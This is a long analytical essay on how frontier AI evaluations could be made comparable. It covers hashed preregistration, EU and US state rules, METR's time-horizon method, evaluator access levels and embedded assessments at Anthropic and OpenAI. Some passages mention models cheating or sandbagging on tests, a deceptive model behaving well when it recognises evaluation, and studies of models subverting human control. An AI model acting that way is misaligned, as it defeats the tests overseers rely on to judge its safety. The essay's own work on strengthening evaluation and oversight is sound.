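A developer that doesn't want to publish its plan yet can publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan's text. If anyone changes even one character of the plan, the hash no longer matches. *PRML*, an open-source tool, hashes nine fields, including the test's metric, dataset and pass mark. An independent authority then timestamps the hash. When the developer later reveals the plan, anyone can check it against the hash.

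The tool's maker claims only that the process proves when the criteria existed. The process does not yet connect the criteria to evidence from the test run, so a developer could run a test, write a plan that fits the results, and then get a valid time stamp.

One way to prove that registration came before testing is to register the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this for a study of how researchers can get the result they want by trying different models and settings. On 25 March 2026, after a trial on 14 existing models, the researchers registered the full method and a rule for choosing future models from four companies. Six eligible models came out afterwards, and the researchers could not have tested them before registering because they had no access to them.

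An outside evaluator can use this method with every developer, but a developer has its own models long before the public does, so it would need a standing entry, a single plan covering every model it releases over the next year or two. Models that it began training well after the filing date could not have influenced the plan. If two developers filed the same standing entry, they would be running the same test under the same conditions, so their results would be comparable.

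Sealing creates three technical problems, all of which a registry could solve:

- **Redaction.** *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how models' behaviour drifts in long coding sessions, published hashes for 15 planning documents. Six of the copies for reviewers failed the check simply because the authors had removed their names. A registry could hash each field separately, so that a developer could reveal its cut-off and keep its scaffold secret.
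- **Guessing.** A cut-off in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, and anyone could compute the hash of each one until they found a match. Adding a long random string to each field before hashing prevents this.
- **Spare entries.** A developer could seal four plans with cut-offs of 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, then reveal the one that suited its score. The registry would have to publish the number of sealed entries and require developers to open all of them by their due dates.

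*PRML* has almost no users, according to its maker. The best objection so far, which the maker also reports, came from a company that assesses AI systems for clients. The company's assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, so its clients may not need a separate seal. That is reasonable when the client trusts the assessor, but it helps the public less, because they usually see neither the plan nor its date. The maker read 29 published case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and could work out the rule for passing in only three.

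### Where the comparison with drug trials is weak

A developer may produce many versions of a model while testing it, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial. Carro and colleagues suggest naming in advance which tests will track progress during development and which are reserved for the finished model. Only the tests of the finished model would need a full entry with a cut-off. But the developer decides which version is finished. If one version scores 47%, A could declare it unfinished, train it a little more and test the new version. The registry should therefore require results for every version given the registered test. Even then, a reader might be unable to tell whether the extra training reduced the model's capability or only its score on that test.

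Tests also go out of date within months. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, share ISED's concern that rigid standards could hold back better testing. This is a good argument against a registry that takes weeks to approve an entry, but filing an entry need take only an afternoon. A developer could replace an outdated test through a dated amendment, with the old version still visible, and run both tests on one model so that readers could relate the old test's results to the new one's. This is a sound answer if the developer files the amendment before the runs it affects, since one filed afterwards only explains the change.

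Secrecy is harder to reconcile with registration. Sealing an entry hides its text but not its existence, and an entry labelled "biology, due 1 June" could tell rivals that a launch is near. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* adds that gaps in a registry could point novices towards dangerous research that others had left out. If a team registers a study and then publishes nothing, others may infer that it found something. A registry could give the subject and due date only to a government body and publish a quarterly count of entries. That would protect the information, but the public would have to trust officials to notice a missing result. This seems the weakest of the replies to these objections, because it fails for the tests that matter most.

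Registration need not discourage exploratory work. Testers often discover what a model can do by trying things nobody planned, and a registry can accept such findings in a separate category. The Network already advises evaluators to tag each run's log as debugging, development or final testing. A model's success at a dangerous task is equally good evidence of danger whether or not the test was planned. Selection is a much bigger problem for claims of safety, because a developer can produce failures by choosing weak prompts or stopping early. A sensible rule would accept any finding that a model is dangerous, but require registered tests for a claim that it is below a threshold.

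### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text on severe risks, which its lead drafters expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

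A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This report is separate from the model reports that developers publish, and the AI Office keeps it confidential where the law requires.

The Code's Appendix 3 requires that model evaluations have three qualities, according to the Network. Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three in 2024, with these definitions:

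| Quality | Meaning | What would violate it in A's hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true of the test setting and does not come from faults in the method | Tasks with broken files, counted as failures |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A small token budget that no real attacker would accept |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | No record of the prompts or the scaffold |

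According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix also requires testers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match the abilities of likely attackers. These requirements concern quality and do not prescribe a common test, scaffold or budget, so two developers could satisfy them with quite different set-ups and produce scores that aren't comparable. Lighter tests during development are exempt from the appendix.

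Signatories must set and justify their own danger thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, in a safety framework. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. Each update must have a version number, a date and an explanation, so an official could see that a developer had moved a threshold shortly before a release. But the deadline doesn't depend on when the tests are run, so a developer could already know its scores when it confirms the framework.

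### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53 makes more information public but requires less detail. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers covered by the law must publish a safety framework, post a report on their website before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, called its approach "very light-touch". The law lets each developer choose the tests and thresholds in its framework.

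Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state has opened a registration process for them. This process does not register their tests. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

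| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | General standards of quality; no common test | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses; audits from 2028 |
| **Format** | Report to the AI Office | Framework and report on the developer's website | Published framework | Published framework |
| **Timing** | Full assessment before release | Report before others get the model | Incident reports within 72 hours | Audits every year |
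| **Thresholds** | Developer sets and justifies them | Developer sets them | Developer sets them | Developer sets them |
| **Who sees the information** | AI Office | Public; a state office receives risk assessments | Public sees the framework | Public sees the framework; auditors see more |
| **Possible gatekeeper** | AI Office | None before release; the state can fine later | None before release; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Auditors |

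### Who could insist on registration

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can request information, require protections, take a model off the market and impose fines, as Paskov and colleagues set out. Enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Office could ask signatories to attach a test plan to the framework they already have to confirm. This would add little work, since a careful team writes such a plan anyway. A plan filed within four weeks of the notification would often predate the final tests.

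Auditors in Illinois could have a similar effect from 2028 by refusing to count an unregistered test as evidence that a model was below a threshold. They would be in a weaker position than the AI Office, because a developer that pays for its own audit may look for a less demanding auditor.

McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that a model is registered before they use it, much as banks must check their customers' identities, and would fine those that do not. A customer such as a bank or a cloud company could already write the same condition into a contract, without a new law, and extend it to safety tests. *PRML*'s maker has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 to find such a customer or a paying client, or to have another testing tool build in the seals as an option. If none of these happens, the project will go into maintenance mode.

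## Outside evaluators testing every developer the same way

Even with disclosure and registration, each developer still runs its own tests. An outside evaluator could instead run the same protocol on every developer's models, as Gray Swan does with its cheating tracker. The tasks, grading, scaffold and budget would then be the same for every model, and readers would not have to piece them together from several reports. METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measurements of this kind.

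### How METR turns successes into hours

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a trading tool by writing code for graphics chips, took them about eight hours.

Each model then attempts the same tasks in a shared set of scaffolds, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The method assumes that the logarithm of a model's odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises, which gives

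chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Two invented models with the same horizon of 16 hours can still differ a good deal:

| Human time for the task | Model A (k = 1) | Model B (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 67% |
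| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 33% |

Model A is more reliable on short jobs, and model B is more likely to finish a very long one. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which would distinguish the two models because A's would be four hours and B's would be one hour.

The straight-line assumption is only roughly right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for models as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

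The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move all the horizons together by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could really be 4 or 23. The trend would also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, because those tasks would look too short and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

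### What happens when the tasks change

In early 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. It also recalculated the horizons of many older models. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes on the old set to 4 minutes on the new one. Without the recalculation, a new model with a horizon of 8 minutes on the new set would have looked slightly worse than GPT-4, when its horizon was twice as long.

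METR earlier estimated the pace of progress at a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put the new pace at about tenfold a year. The newer figure describes recent models, so part of the change is probably a real acceleration rather than an effect of the new tasks.

The revised set soon became too easy again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and for most of them METR had estimated the time a human would need rather than measured it. Another commentary, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. It also objected that METR tested models in a shared scaffold rather than in Claude Code or Codex,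 the developers' own coding software, and so missed much of the progress that programmers had noticed in 2025.

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues warned that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, and they added longer tasks and some that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

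These tasks fill a gap in the older ones, since developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can mark. But the new tasks are harder to use for comparison. If no model produces a useful evaluation, the task cannot rank the models, just as a saturated test cannot. The marks also depend on the opinions of METR's staff, so another organisation could get different results from the same task.

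### Why one protocol can still give unequal results

A uniform protocol fixes what the evaluator does. The developer still controls what the evaluator has to work with:

| What must be equal | What can go wrong if it is not |
|---|---|
| Model version | One developer provides the final model, another an early version |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters lower one model's score |
| Time and usage limits | The evaluator cannot finish the runs or repeat faulty ones |
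| Help with elicitation | Only one developer explains which settings suit its model |
| Reasoning records | The evaluator can detect cheating or sandbagging in only one model |

Time and usage limits are easy to underestimate. Six runs of each of the 228 tasks in Fithian's data make 1,368 runs. If a run takes three hours on average, an evaluator would finish in less than two days at a developer that allows 100 runs at once, but would need more than eight days at one that allows 20. With only three days at the second developer, the evaluator would complete about a third of the runs and might have to drop the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model.

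Poor access usually makes a model look less capable, but it can also make a model look more capable by hiding cheating. Suppose that both developers' models solve 40% of tasks honestly and cheat on another 20%. With A's reasoning records, the evaluator catches 90% of the cheating and reports a score of 42%. Without B's records, it catches half and reports 50%.

### Levels of access

Evaluators often describe their access in vague terms, which makes such differences hard to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a shared vocabulary. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine the first two into three levels:

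| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see the probabilities behind each output, or fine-tune on chosen data | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods and the error rates of its filters | A large rise in ability |
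| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal activity and training signals | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Deeper access mainly helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous ability. For example, an evaluator that can see output probabilities can estimate how often a rare answer would appear without drawing thousands of samples. Apollo Research (2026) also argues for white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well throughout a black-box evaluation.

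An access level does not specify every condition in the earlier table. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category includes plain prompting, but also visible reasoning, a version of the model without refusal training, and the option to turn filters off. Two black-box tests can therefore differ in the ways that change a score most, so evaluators should report these details as well as the level.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Charnock and colleagues think that an evaluator with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. A drawback of a long testing period is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

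Deeper access also carries risks for developers. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. If an evaluator works with every developer, its staff may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

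### The AEF-1 standard in practice

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for their work under the name AEF-1. One of them is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it applies AEF-1 to its own biological tests:

- **Access.** It tests a version as close as possible to the one users will get, and requests another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received and whether its access was insufficient.
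- **Money.** It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and discloses the funding either way.
- **Control.** It chooses the methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see them first and can identify confidential business information.
- **Redaction.** Developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

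SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 to protect its questions. It shares some of them with no one outside the organisation and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the rest. Developers get only summary scores, so they cannot train against individual questions.

These rules would help a reader judge whether SecureBio's results for two developers are comparable, but can't ensure that they are. A developer can decline SecureBio's request for a model without safeguards. AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluation but doesn't specify the test, so two evaluators could follow it and still run different protocols.

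### METR inside Anthropic

The most in-depth outside work in 2026 took place on developers' premises. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and test scores.

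METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. A central piece of evidence was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Even with this much access, METR could not tell which explanation was right, and that matters when comparing Anthropic with other companies.

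METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used it to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this information could accelerate other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

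Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why outside review is useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,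 but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What OpenAI promised and what it granted

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called on all frontier developers to do the same. The signatories wanted each developer to host several evaluation organisations that had full editorial control and no significant commercial business with the developer.

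OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four organisations, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | Finding faults in training by examining models' internals | Model internals; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
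| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

The assessors' announcements show that this falls far short of the September promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

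Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people for four months, but it also had "scoped rules of access". Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

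In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. The pilots do increase access, but they do not meet Altman's promise.

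Embedded evaluators also won't show whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's unless they study the same question at both companies. METR has worked inside both, but it studied the speed of research at one and will study misaligned behaviour at the other.

### Publishing the evidence or auditing in confidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should put less effort into verifying developers' claims. Cotra thinks that most of these claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator that "verifies" such a claim mostly adds its own judgement to the developer's. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Developers could then copy safety methods that work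 elsewhere, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

One argument for confidential audits is that evaluators could never publish some evidence, such as a model's most effective attack methods. METR's strongest evidence about Anthropic was also confidential, so an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything might not have seen it. Another argument is that an auditor can give its full findings to a board or a regulator, who can act on them without the public's agreement.

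The two positions conflict most directly over trade secrets. Cotra wants developers to learn from one another's evidence, while Anthropic redacted evidence because other developers could learn from it. Cotra's argument is stronger for safety methods, since everyone gains if a rival's model is better behaved. It is weaker for evidence about faster AI research, because the details that would convince a reader may also help a competitor speed up its own research.

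Deep access does not guarantee useful results in either case. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the promised access produces something useful. An evaluator might spend months inside a company and publish only that it found no serious problem. A modest test run under the same published conditions at each company would be more useful for comparing developers.

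### Money, staff and missing models

Outside evaluators need to be independent of the companies that give them access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but both depend on the developer for computing. METR has also received access and free tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer can therefore punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing access or computing, even if it pays the evaluator nothing. Goodfire is harder to describe as independent. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

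Evaluators with other sources of support also face suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. A government body doesn't need the developers' money, but staff at the American testing centre also report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Using several evaluators with different backers would reduce the influence of any one of them but create more work for everyone.

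There may not be enough people for that work. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. The same study at five developers would take about 140, or roughly three people working for a year. If each developer released four major models a year and every model needed a study this deep, answering a single question would take about 12 full-time staff. Routine automated tests need far fewer people, so it makes sense to run them on every model and save embedded work for the most worrying cases.

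Having more staff doesn't help an evaluator test a model that the developer won't provide. An evaluator can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but Charnock and colleagues warn that filters then hide its full ability and usage limits may leave too few runs for a reliable result. Evaluators can't test models kept for internal use at all without the developer's cooperation. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse access, so the models missing from a comparison may be among the most dangerous. Evaluators should list every model they asked for and did not get, so that readers don't take a missing score as a sign that the model is safe.

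### Whether companies act on the findings

An outside test can inform the public even if the developer ignores it, but it makes a model safer only if somebody responds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, looked for such responses. The center's researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026.

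| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A company counted as responding only if it documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem without saying so would count as not having responded. The 86% is therefore the share of findings with no public evidence of a response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. But outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so customers and regulators have to decide whether to rely on the model without knowing whether the problem remains.

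Governments did little more, as the researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. If developers had a duty to respond, they would at least have to state publicly whether they had fixed a problem, and the evaluator could rerun the same test to check.
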